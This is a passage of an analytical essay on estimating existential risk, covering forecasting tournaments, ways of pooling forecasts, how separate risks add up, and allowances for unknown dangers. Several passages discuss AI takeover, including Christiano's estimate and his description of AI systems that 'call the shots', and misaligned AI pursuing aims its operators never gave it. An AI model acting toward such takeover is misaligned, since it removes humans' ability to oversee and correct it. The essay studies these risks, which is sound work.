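Few participants changed their minds after four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this hard to explain if participants weighed evidence impartially, and easier to explain if they looked for evidence that supported their existing beliefs, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would ever prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the near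 future. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

Participants who commented on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* recalled waiting more than a week for replies and dealing with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Half the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

A later project suggests that more time would not have narrowed the disagreement much. In 2023 the institute brought together 22 people at opposite ends of the debate about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics at 0.1 percent. After 50 to 100 hours they understood one another's arguments well but had hardly changed their estimates. They also looked for events before 2030 that might bring the two groups closer together. Learning whether the most useful of these had happened would, on average, close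 only about one point of the 25-point gap.

Yet both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and the loss of half the population, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the danger would arrive. Even if the sceptics' low estimate for this century is right, it could still be hard to keep the total below 1 percent in later centuries.

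Who chose to take part may have biased the results in either direction. Karger says the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. But he also knows of three superforecasters who declined because they thought there was nothing to worry about. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates.

People also find small probabilities hard to express. When the institute surveyed the public, those who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. An institute employee said that experts and superforecasters were probably less prone to this, but the tournament did not test whether they were. Comparing a risk with a more familiar one can help. In her interview with Karger, Rodriguez first guessed that fewer than one American in a million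 dies of a bee or wasp sting. After hearing that lightning kills about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. For extinction, forecasters have no table of known cases to use for comparison.

Ord's estimates are higher than most of these, but not all. His 3.3 percent for engineered pandemics is about three times the specialists' figure for pathogens of every kind and 275 times the superforecasters'. Part of the gap arises because he covers a longer period and counts catastrophes that leave people alive. But those catastrophes would have to be hundreds of times more likely than extinction to explain a gap of 275 times. For nuclear war, Ord's estimate is the lower one. Specialists gave extinction alone a 0.55 percent chance, more than five times his figure for any existential catastrophe from nuclear war, including those short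 of extinction.

### Checking the forecasters against events

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were similarly accurate overall, but that both had underestimated progress in AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to that result and the actual results on three standard tests of language models, compared with 24.6 percent for experts.

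According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the researcher Jacob Steinhardt found the same pattern in a separate experiment, which collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, and still did so in the second year, when machine-learning researchers had improved.

The tournament does not directly show that people who expected too little of AI also expected too little danger from it. Its organisers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk, and the people most and least worried about AI did not differ much in their short-term forecasts. Many of the questions were also easy in a way that forecasting extinction is not, because assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue, did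 better than most individuals.

The superforecasters' own answers give a stronger reason to revise their figure for AI. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked what the risk would be if artificial general intelligence existed by 2070, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters who replied gave a median of 0.225 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 without that assumption. With it, they gave 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200. The same assumption raised the AI experts' figure for 2100 from 2 percent to 6 percent.

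The superforecasters' number was low partly because they doubted such AI would arrive in time, and events since then have weakened the case for those doubts. They gave only a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom, author of a well-known book on superintelligence, would say by 2030 that general AI exists. For someone who now thinks general AI is almost certain by 2070, the conditional figures are the better starting point. On those figures, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI alone is about 1 percent, which leaves out other causes and catastrophes with survivors.

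Another result favours lower estimates. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts were less worried than the rest. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, and 0.24 percent among the top AI experts, though there were only five of them. If skill at predicting others' forecasts goes with accuracy over a century, these are the estimates to trust, but nobody knows whether it does. Superforecasters also had an advantage on this measure, because they are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, and they scored well mainly by predicting each other's views.

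### Newer estimates by cause

Estimates since the tournament cover different events and periods, so the table gives the event and period for each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave his figures in lectures and an interview in November 2026. The nuclear figures come from a study announced in *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024), by Open Nuclear Network and the Forecasting Research Institute. The last two estimates are from the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), on how AI language models might help people cause epidemics.

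| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction from AI, or permanent disempowerment about as severe | Next 100 years | 5% (median) |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Next year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if AI development continues as fast as possible | Next 3 years | About 50% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people | By 2045 | 5% |
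| Superforecasters, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people | By 2045 | 1% |
| Biology and security experts, 2025 | An epidemic that people cause kills more than 100,000 | Each year | 0.3% |
| Biology and security experts, 2025 | The same, if AI matches top virologists at solving laboratory problems | Each year | 1.5% |

Only the AI rows describe existential catastrophes. A nuclear war that killed 10 million people would be among the worst events in history, but more than 99 percent of humanity would survive. To get an existential risk from the nuclear or epidemic figures, a forecaster must also estimate the chance that such a catastrophe becomes hundreds of times worse. The 2022 participants disagreed most about this chance.

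Two older Metaculus forecasts have the same problem of definition, because neither is a forecast of existential catastrophe. Hadshar lists a forecast of a 4 percent chance that an AI failure will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and Williams lists a 2021 forecast of a 0.17 percent chance that disease will kill more than 95 percent of people by then.

Christiano's figures for AI takeover are far above anything in the tournament. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he means a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" as humans do today, and even a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the American military. He thinks many people would probably die, but that human self-determination would end even if they did not. If permanent, such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe even without extinction.

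The wider definition cannot explain the whole difference. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. If the chance of a takeover in the next year is 10 percent and only one takeover in a hundred would kill everyone, the risk of extinction is one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher. Christiano also expects AI to advance far faster than the superforecasters did. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there might be a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, notes that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

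His estimate is still one person's judgement, like Ord's, and he stressed that he was speaking for himself and not the board. But a risk of 10 percent in one year would put the total for the century at 10 percent or more, whatever the risk in the other 99 years. Even if his estimate is ten times too high, the risk in that one year would reach 1 percent, the limit for the whole century.

### Turning many estimates into one

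Faced with figures this far apart, people often pool them, and the rule they choose can matter more than the estimates. Suppose five forecasters put the same risk at 0.01, 0.05, 0.2, 1 and 10 percent. The median is the middle value, 0.2 percent. The average is their sum divided by five:

(0.01 + 0.05 + 0.2 + 1 + 10) / 5 = 2.25 percent

The geometric mean multiplies them together and takes the fifth root:

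(0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 1 × 10)^(1/5) = 0.001^(1/5) ≈ 0.25 percent

Averaging the five opinions gives an estimate above 1 percent for this risk alone, while taking their median or geometric mean gives about a quarter of that or less.

The average depends mostly on the highest estimate. The forecaster at 10 percent contributes 2 of the 2.25 percentage points, and the other four average 0.3 percent. The geometric mean is as sensitive to proportional changes in low estimates as in high ones. If the most optimistic forecaster said 0.0001 percent instead of 0.01, the geometric mean would fall from 0.25 to 0.1 percent, while the average would barely change. If that forecaster said zero, the geometric mean would be zero too, however worried the others were. Neither change would affect the median, but it would also stay at 0.2 percent if the most worried forecaster moved from 10 percent to 90.

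Each rule suits a different idea of why people disagree. If one of the five has the right model of the world and nobody can tell which, there is a one in five chance that the risk is 10 percent, and the overall probability is the average, 2.25 percent. If instead all five are estimating the same quantity and each is wrong by some random multiple, as likely to be three times too high as three times too low, the geometric mean cancels much of the error. Forecasters often take the geometric mean of odds instead of probabilities, which gives 0.26 percent here and makes almost no difference for small risks. The median is the safest choice if some answers may be careless or insincere.

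The tournament's organisers used medians, and on the questions with known outcomes the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. This is good evidence for pooling forecasts, but not for using the median to estimate very small risks. Many of those questions were about quantities such as the price of hydrogen, where one extreme answer is usually a mistake, but an extreme estimate of extinction risk may come from the only person who has noticed the danger.

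The choice of averaging method matters in real surveys as well. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or similar disempowerment within a hundred years, but their mean estimate was 14.4 percent. For extinction from AI by 2100, the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts gave medians of 0.38 and 3 percent. The mean of these medians is 1.7 percent and the geometric mean is 1.1 percent, so AI alone is just over the 1 percent threshold even with the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to high estimates.

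Karger advises people to run their calculations with each group's number before pooling the numbers. Matt Clancy did so in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study of whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger from biotechnology. He regarded the tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes. Many of his results depended on whether he used the superforecasters' estimates or the experts', which a single pooled figure would have hidden.

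## Combining the separate estimates into one total

The obvious way to combine separate risks into one total is to add them. The sum tends to be slightly high because it counts a future with two catastrophes twice, but this error is tiny when the total is near 1 percent. Much larger errors come from which risks people include or leave out, and from how they estimate each one.

### Limits on the total

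Imagine 1,000 equally likely ways the coming century could go. Engineered pandemics cause an existential catastrophe in 20 of them and nuclear war does so in 10, so the risks are 2 percent and 1 percent. If no future contains both, 30 futures contain at least one, and the total is 3 percent. If 4 futures contain both, adding 20 and 10 counts those 4 twice, and the right number is 26. In general,

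P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The last term cannot be negative, so the total is never more than the sum. Bringing in further risks one at a time extends the result to a list of any length, and mathematicians call it the union bound. The total also can't be less than the largest single risk, since the 20 pandemic futures remain however often nuclear war happens. For risks p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ,

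largest p ≤ total ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

These limits hold however the risks are related. A more exact answer needs an assumption, and the usual one is independence, which means that learning whether one catastrophe happens would not change the chance of another. The chance of avoiding them all is then the product of the chances of avoiding each, just as it is for successive years:

total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

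For the pandemic and the nuclear war this gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or 2.98 percent.

Whether adding the estimates gives the exact total depends on what each one measures. If each gives the chance that a particular cause will be the one that finishes humanity, the sum is exact, because extinction can happen only once and no future is counted twice. If each gives the chance that a cause *would* finish humanity provided nothing else did so first, the estimates can overlap. People who publish estimates seldom say which they mean. For two independent risks of 10 percent, the total is 20 percent under the first reading and 19 percent under the second. For two independent risks of 0.5 percent, the totals are 1 percent and 0.9975 percent.

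### Adding up Ord's table

Ord's table has eleven separate causes. The total they imply depends on how often the catastrophes would fall in the same future.

| Assumption | Total from Ord's rows |
|---|---|
| No future contains two of the catastrophes | 19.0% |
| The risks are independent | 17.8% |
| Ord's own stated total | 16.7% |
| The smaller risks strike only in futures where AI does too | 10% |

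*Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on Ord's book, describes much the same check, which Ord recommends. It is to assume independence, then complete correlation, then complete anti-correlation, and see how much the result changes. Here it changes little, and even the lowest total is ten times the 1 percent threshold.

Ord's total of one in six, or 16.7 percent, is a little below the 17.8 percent expected if the risks were independent. The difference fits his view that we should expect "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". It could also come from rounding, since 17.8 percent is about one in 5.6.

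Four categories (AI, engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human-made risks) account for nearly all of Ord's total. The other seven add up to 0.32 percent. An error in one of those seven estimates hardly affects the total, but together they equal about a third of the 1 percent limit.

### When a sum can settle the question

If a complete list of sound estimates adds up to less than 1 percent, the total risk is below 1 percent. By the union bound, this is true however the risks are related.

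A sum above 1 percent doesn't prove that the total risk is above 1 percent. Two risks of 0.6 percent add up to 1.2 percent, but the total could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.2 percent, depending on how much the risks overlap. If the overlap is unknown, the total is certain to exceed 1 percent only when at least one risk exceeds it alone. Ord's table has four such risks, so a critic who wants to bring his total below 1 percent has to dispute all four estimates.

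Treating risks as independent, instead of simply adding them, barely lowers a total near 1 percent. For any risk p, the chance of avoiding it, 1 − p, is at most e^(−p). If independent risks add up to s, the chance of avoiding them all is therefore at most e^(−s), and the total risk is at least 1 − e^(−s). When s is 1 percent, this lower bound is 0.995 percent, so the sum overstates the total by at most 0.005 of a percentage point. That is far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of a human-made risk. In an online discussion of a study by Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, Elga agreed that the interaction between risks makes very little difference when all of them are close to zero. A commenter replied that even 10 percent is close enough to zero.

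### Shared causes

Risks are rarely independent, because the same events and conditions can raise several at once. Suppose a war between great powers has a 20 percent chance of happening this century and would greatly increase the risks from both nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics.

| | Chance | Nuclear risk | Pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | 20% | 2% | 3% |
| No great-power war | 80% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
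| Average for the century | | 0.48% | 0.68% |

The two averages add up to 1.16 percent. If the risks were independent, the chance of both catastrophes would be 0.48 percent of 0.68 percent, or about 0.003 percent. But war multiplies one risk by 20 and the other by 30, so both are high in the same futures, and the chance of both catastrophes is nearly four times higher, at 0.012 percent. Subtracting this overlap lowers the total only from 1.16 to 1.15 percent, so adding the two risks is still almost exactly right.

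For a shared cause to bring this total below 1 percent, the two catastrophes would almost always have to happen together. Suppose instead that the war has only a 1 percent chance of happening, that it would have a 60 percent chance of causing each catastrophe, and that neither can happen without it. Each risk is then 0.6 percent, the chance of both is 0.36 percent, and the total is 0.84 percent. If someone's estimates add up to well over 1 percent, correlation can bring the total below 1 percent only if the risks have a similarly strong shared cause. One catastrophe can also make another less likely. A nuclear war that destroyed the computer industry would delay dangerous AI, which makes it less likely that both happen and moves the total closer to the sum of the separate risks.

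*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay on how global threats interact, criticizes existential risk research, including *The Precipice*, for treating the risks as almost independent. The union bound does not assume independence, so this is not a valid objection to adding the estimates. It is a better objection to the estimates themselves. In the example above, a nuclear specialist and a biologist who both assumed a peaceful century would each estimate 0.1 percent. Their estimates would add up to 0.2 percent, but the true total is almost six times higher.

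### Counting the same danger twice

Great-power war is a risk factor, meaning that it raises other risks, so its effect belongs in their rows. In the example, removing any chance of war would cut the total from 1.15 to 0.2 percent, so war accounts for about 0.95 of a percentage point. Adding a third row for war at 0.95 percent would count that contribution twice and raise the total to 2.1 percent.

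Ord makes the same comparison for the real world. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if war between great powers were ruled out for the next century, perhaps a tenth of all existential risk would disappear. A tenth of one in six is about 1.7 percentage points, more than a hundred times his figure for all natural risks. This amount should not be added to the 19 percent, because his other rows already include it.

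Ord warns that the contributions of risk factors overlap and need not add up to the total. If a catastrophe requires both a war and a particular weapon, abolishing either would remove the whole risk, so each accounts for 100 percent of it.

Climate change is both a direct risk and a risk factor, meaning that it raises other risks. Ord puts the direct risk at 0.1 percent and guesses that climate change adds between 0.1 and 1 percent as a risk factor, mainly because it strains relations between countries and uses up their capacity to deal with other problems. He suggests that this strain might raise the largest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. By his figures, that would add about 1.2 percentage points, slightly above the top of his range, though he said he was only sketching. Only the direct 0.1 percent belongs in the climate row, because the rest is an increase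 in other risks.

Checking how each risk in the table would end humanity's prospects catches most of these errors. If a risk could do so only by causing another risk in the table, its row should be removed.

Two categories can also overlap when neither is a risk factor. According to Hadshar, teams in the 2022 forecasting tournament listed nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways an AI might kill everyone. An AI that released an engineered virus could count towards the AI row, the pathogen row or both. Similarly, a permanent dictatorship enforced by AI could count towards the AI row in Ord's table, the "other human-made risks" row, which includes dystopias, or both.

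Categories can also leave gaps. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird asks what Ord's 10 percent for misaligned AI covers. It clearly includes AI that pursues aims its operators never gave it. It may not include AI that tries to obey but makes a catastrophic mistake, AI that faithfully serves a tyrant, AI that follows values humanity will later regret, or AI with no aims that upsets the balance between nuclear powers. Aird suspects that several of these matter about as much as the one Ord stresses. If Ord left them out, the true figure for AI is higher than 10 percent.

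Adding the separate estimates gives too high a total if the risks overlap and too low a total if some risks are left out. An argument that the total is below 1 percent still holds if some risks were counted twice, but it can fail if any were omitted. The reverse is true of an argument that the total is above 1 percent.

### Catastrophes that take two blows

The gap that critics mention most often is compound risk, where humanity would survive either of two events but not both. *Compound existential risk*, an EA Forum reference entry, illustrates this with the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two planes on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to the one where they collided, which became so congested that planes had to taxi on the take-off runway. Neither the attack nor the congestion would have killed the passengers without the other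 mistakes made that day.

Ord doubts that combinations of disasters add much to the total risk. If two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. The best counterargument he can think of is that milder disasters are more common. Suppose each event also has a milder form with a 1 in 10 chance, and that the two milder forms together would be as bad as one severe event. The chance of both milder forms is then 1 in 100, so a list of only the two severe events would leave out a third risk of the same size.

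The tournament's forecasts give a rough idea of how large this missing row might be. Superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 4 percent for nuclear weapons, 2.13 percent for AI and 1.8 percent for pathogens. If these catastrophes are independent, the chances of the three pairs add up to about 0.2 percent. Specialists gave 8 percent for nuclear weapons and 12 percent for AI, which under the same assumption makes the chance of that pair alone 0.96 percent, almost the entire 1 percent allowance. But these are the chances that both disasters happen, and most such pairs would probably not be fatal to humanity. Decades might separate the two, giving survivors time to recover.

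Shared causes barely change the chance of at least one catastrophe, but in the wartime example they nearly quadrupled the chance of both catastrophes happening.

One disaster can also make another more likely without striking at the same time. Ord considered a case in which extreme climate change has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would make a fatal pandemic ten times as likely. Using his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, this adds less than 0.005 of a percentage point. But if climate change did the same to engineered pandemics, which he puts at 1 in 30, it would add 1.5 percentage points. Arden Koehler, one of his interviewers, concluded that a risk factor matters most when it acts on a risk that is already large. Ord said he had not seen a convincing argument for such an effect and would welcome attempts to make one. He also said that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for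 the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is much more dangerous than he does, largely because of indirect effects like these.

### Figures that do not measure the same thing

Estimates must cover the same outcome and the same period to be added together. Adding the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI to their 4 percent for a nuclear *catastrophe* gives 4.4 percent, which is not a useful figure because it mixes two different outcomes. Using their 0.074 percent for extinction from nuclear weapons instead gives a total of 0.45 percent.

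Forecasts of different events can look contradictory when they are not. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* contrasts Metaculus's forecast of a 0.3 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 with other Metaculus questions, which imply a 12 percent chance of losing more than 95 percent of the population. Both can be right, but only if about one in 40 such collapses leads to extinction.

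Medians cause a subtler problem. Suppose three forecasters each worry about a different threat.

| | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war | Their own total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Forecaster 2 | 0.1% | 3% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| Forecaster 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

The medians for the three threats add up to 0.3 percent, although every forecaster thinks the risks add up to 3.2 percent. The geometric means also give too low a total, 0.93 percent, which is just under the 1 percent threshold. The ordinary averages are 1.07 percent for each threat and add up to the forecasters' total of 3.2 percent. Adding medians can also give too high a total. If each forecaster gave 1 percent to two of the threats and zero to the third, with a different threat at zero each time, the medians would add up to 3 percent, but each forecaster's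 own total would be 2 percent.

Something like this may have happened in the tournament. The superforecasters' medians for extinction by 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes add up to 0.47 percent. Their median for all causes, asked separately, was 1 percent. No one with a complete list of causes could consistently believe both, because the total would exceed the union bound. The pathogen figure is the sum of two medians, 0.01 percent for engineered pathogens and 0.0018 percent for natural ones.

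Part of the gap may come from causes the organisers did not ask about. But for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, the same four rows add up to 8 percent and the median answer to the separate question was 9 percent, so the list seems to have covered most of what forecasters had in mind. Estimates of extinction probably vary by larger multiples than estimates of catastrophe, which would make adding their medians less reliable.

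Whether the superforecasters' total falls below 1 percent per century depends on how it is calculated. Adding their medians gives 0.47 percent between 2022 and 2100, which is equivalent to 0.6 percent per century at a constant rate. Their direct answer of 1 percent for the same period is equivalent to 1.3 percent per century. A better method is to add up each person's own estimates first and then pool the totals.

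### Longer lists and larger totals

Splitting one risk into two often raises the estimated total, even though the total should stay the same. This happens because people tend to give an event a higher probability when its description spells out the ways it could happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities.

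Brenner and Koehler (1999) set out the formula in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*. If s(A) is the strength of the evidence a person sees for A, the judged probability of A against the alternative B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

When people judge one possibility against several others lumped together, they see less evidence for the group than they would see for its members one by one. If a murder has five equally likely suspects, each can be given a support of 1, where support measures how strong the evidence seems. Someone judging one suspect should give the other four a combined support of 4, so the probability that this suspect is guilty is 1/5. If lumping the four together halves their support to 2, the probability rises to 1/3. Five people who each judged a different suspect this way would give probabilities that add up to 167 percent.

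Doctors' separate estimates of mutually exclusive outcomes can add up to well over 100 percent. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average answers were 14, 26, 55 and 69 percent, which add up to 164. When medical students were given only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, they gave 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99. The excess therefore does not come simply from favouring whatever outcome the question asks about.

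The same thing happens outside medicine. Karmarkar (2022) cites experiments on financial audits, product failures and trial verdicts in which listing more causes raised the probability people gave to the outcome. The 2023 survey of AI researchers may be another case. Respondents gave a higher probability to extinction or similar disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI than to the same outcome caused by AI advances in general, even though the second includes the first.

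More information can make the excess worse. Brenner and Koehler describe an experiment with five murder suspects in which the probabilities of guilt added up to more when participants read stronger evidence against all five, even though that evidence could not have raised the true total above 100 percent. People who spend years reading about every global threat may make a similar error, but the sum would not reveal it because existential risks do not have to add up to any fixed number.

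This does not mean the shorter list is always right. In another experiment, Redelmeier and colleagues told 59 doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", assigning 50 percent to "none of the above". The others were given three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and assigned a total of 69 percent to those three and "none of the above". The longer list may have reminded doctors of illnesses they had overlooked. The researchers recommend splitting up broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail.

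The error does not always run in the same direction. Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that some judgements added up to too much and others to too little. When people know almost nothing about either of two possibilities, they may give both a low probability even though one must be true. The tournament's extinction medians also added up to less than the separately judged total, the reverse of what support theory predicts.

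A model from cosmology shows how far the length of a list can drive the result when there is no evidence about any of the entries. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, consider civilisations that must survive N independent threats before they can last for a very long time. Knowing nothing about a threat, they treat every survival rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of one half. The chance of surviving all of them is then

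(1/2)^N

If someone who knows nothing about the threats gives each one an independent 50 percent chance of being survived, the chance of surviving them all is 50 percent with one threat, 3 percent with five, and about 1 in 1,000 with ten. But someone equally ignorant could treat "all early threats" as a single item and get 50 percent again. The difference comes entirely from how each person divided up the dangers.

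Gerig and two colleagues then apply a version of the doomsday argument, which treats our early place in our civilisation's possible history as evidence that most civilisations end early. If long-lived civilisations contain a million times as many people as short-lived ones, a civilisation's chance of lasting falls from 50 percent to 7 percent if it faces one threat, and from 25 percent to about 1 percent if it faces two. They disagree with one another about an assumption that would cancel this adjustment completely.

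Splitting a risk into more categories can inflate the total if people have a smallest number they are willing to write down. Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change may be such a number. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no way climate change could plausibly cause extinction or permanent collapse, and that his figure mostly reflects the chance that the models have missed something. Aird was surprised that Ord rated other environmental damage as high as nuclear war. While 1 in 1,000 may be sensible for climate change as a whole, someone who split it into heat, crop failure, rising seas and ocean acidification, and gave each 1 in 1,000 for the same reason, would quadruple the estimate without learning anything new. Ten such categories would add up to 1 percent. It is safer to estimate the risk for the whole category first and then divide it.

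## Allowing for unknown risks and mistaken arguments

Even if a list of estimates adds up to less than 1 percent, the total risk may still exceed 1 percent, because the list leaves out dangers nobody has identified and the reasoning behind the estimates may be wrong. Anyone claiming a total below 1 percent has to add one amount for unidentified dangers and another for mistaken reasoning.

### How recently people found the known risks

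In *The Precipice*, Ord imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. He thinks they would have missed most of the risks in his book. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, an essay on the EA Forum, quotes his reasons. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, scientists began to discuss the dangers of AI seriously in the 1950s, and biologists first demonstrated genetic engineering in the 1960s. The idea that human activity could warm the planet dates from 1896, but few people saw it as a risk until the 1980s.

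Natural hazards have a similar history. Scientists learned only in the 1960s that a large asteroid may once have hit Earth, and Sandberg's 2022 lecture slides, *Global and existential risks*, list supervolcanoes among the discoveries of recent decades. These late discoveries matter less for the total, because humanity's long survival also limits the risk from natural hazards nobody has found.

A technology can exist for decades before anyone notices its worst possible effect. The United States built nuclear weapons in 1945, but researchers did not think of nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983. So an unidentified risk might be something people can already cause. It might also depend on a technology that does not exist yet. More research could uncover the first kind, but may not help much with the second until the technology is close. Sandberg says nobody is actively searching for new risks yet.

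### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a drawn ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far through luck, not careful policy.

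Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful nuclear energy as "moonshine". Annoyed, he went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the method, and somebody else would have discovered it anyway. Once the method was public, a few people in each country could have destroyed cities.

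Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn of possible inventions contains at least one black ball, a technology that would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance had first become far stronger. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, it does not give us a number to put in the list. Bostrom counts the death of 15 percent of humanity as devastation, and humanity could recover from that. To estimate the existential risk this century, we would multiply the chance that a black ball exists, the chance that someone draws it in the next hundred years, and the chance that the damage is permanent. If these are 50, 10 and 10 percent, the risk is 0.5 percent. If they are 50, 30 and 30 percent, it is 4.5 percent. We have little evidence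 for choosing one set over the other.

### Attempts to put a number on unknown risks

Ord's allowance for unforeseen human-made risks is 1 in 30, or 3.3 percent, more than three times the 1 percent limit on total risk. It does not include nanotechnology, permanent dictatorship or dangerous experiments, which *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* places in his separate category for other human-made risks. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong put the risk from "unknown consequences" at 0.1 percent, about one thirty-third of Ord's figure. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reports that a 2018 survey of published estimates found no other source that considered unknown risks.

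Pamlin and Armstrong's allowance is small in absolute terms but large compared with the other risks they estimated, apart from AI. Those risks add up to only 0.03 percent, while their range for AI is 0 to 10 percent.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure is not lower because people 50 or 100 years ago would have found it very hard to predict today's greatest risks, and the few who tried did badly. He found it harder to say why the figure is not higher, but one reason he gave is that humanity may get better at managing all such risks within the century.

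The 1930 example can give a rough number. AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war make up 13.4 of the 15.7 percentage points in Ord's table, leaving out the unforeseen row. A list from 1930 without those three would have missed about 86 percent of the risk he now sees. If a fraction u of all risk is missing from a list, and the risks on the list add up to L, then

total = L / (1 − u)

If a list that adds up to 0.3 percent missed as large a share of the risk as the 1930 list did, the total would be 2.1 percent. The total would stay below 1 percent only if the list missed less than 70 percent of the risk. The comparison is loose because Ord's figures cover the century from 2020, not the one from 1930. The same adjustment also cannot apply to every list, since it would raise Ord's own 15.7 percent to more than 100 percent.

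Another method is to ask people for the total risk and subtract their estimates for the causes they can name. The superforecasters' direct estimate of total extinction risk was about half a percentage point higher than the sum of their medians for four causes. Some of that difference could be their allowance for unknown causes, but adding medians can produce such a gap even without one.

A complete classification of possible catastrophes would remove the need to guess. The essay on unknown risks describes an attempt to make one, abandoned after about a dozen categories, which included molecules that jam the machinery of cells and a worldwide loss of the desire to have children. Such categories are easy to invent but too vague for anyone to estimate their probability.

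*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on assessing risk from advanced AI, raises a more basic difficulty. On a standard account, people can assign probabilities only to events they can describe and tell apart. Regulators assessing a new drug already know what liver damage is and need only find out how often the drug causes it, but many possible harms from AI are ones nobody has yet imagined. The paper acknowledges that some probability theorists reject the standard account. Even on that account, people can assign a probability to "an existential catastrophe from a cause not on this list" because they can describe that event, although they have almost no data to base the probability on.

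### The case for a small allowance

The known categories of risk are broad. Wiblin pointed out to Ord that AI covers computing, pandemics cover the life sciences and nuclear war covers physics. He then asked what was left, and Koehler suggested "killer philosophy".

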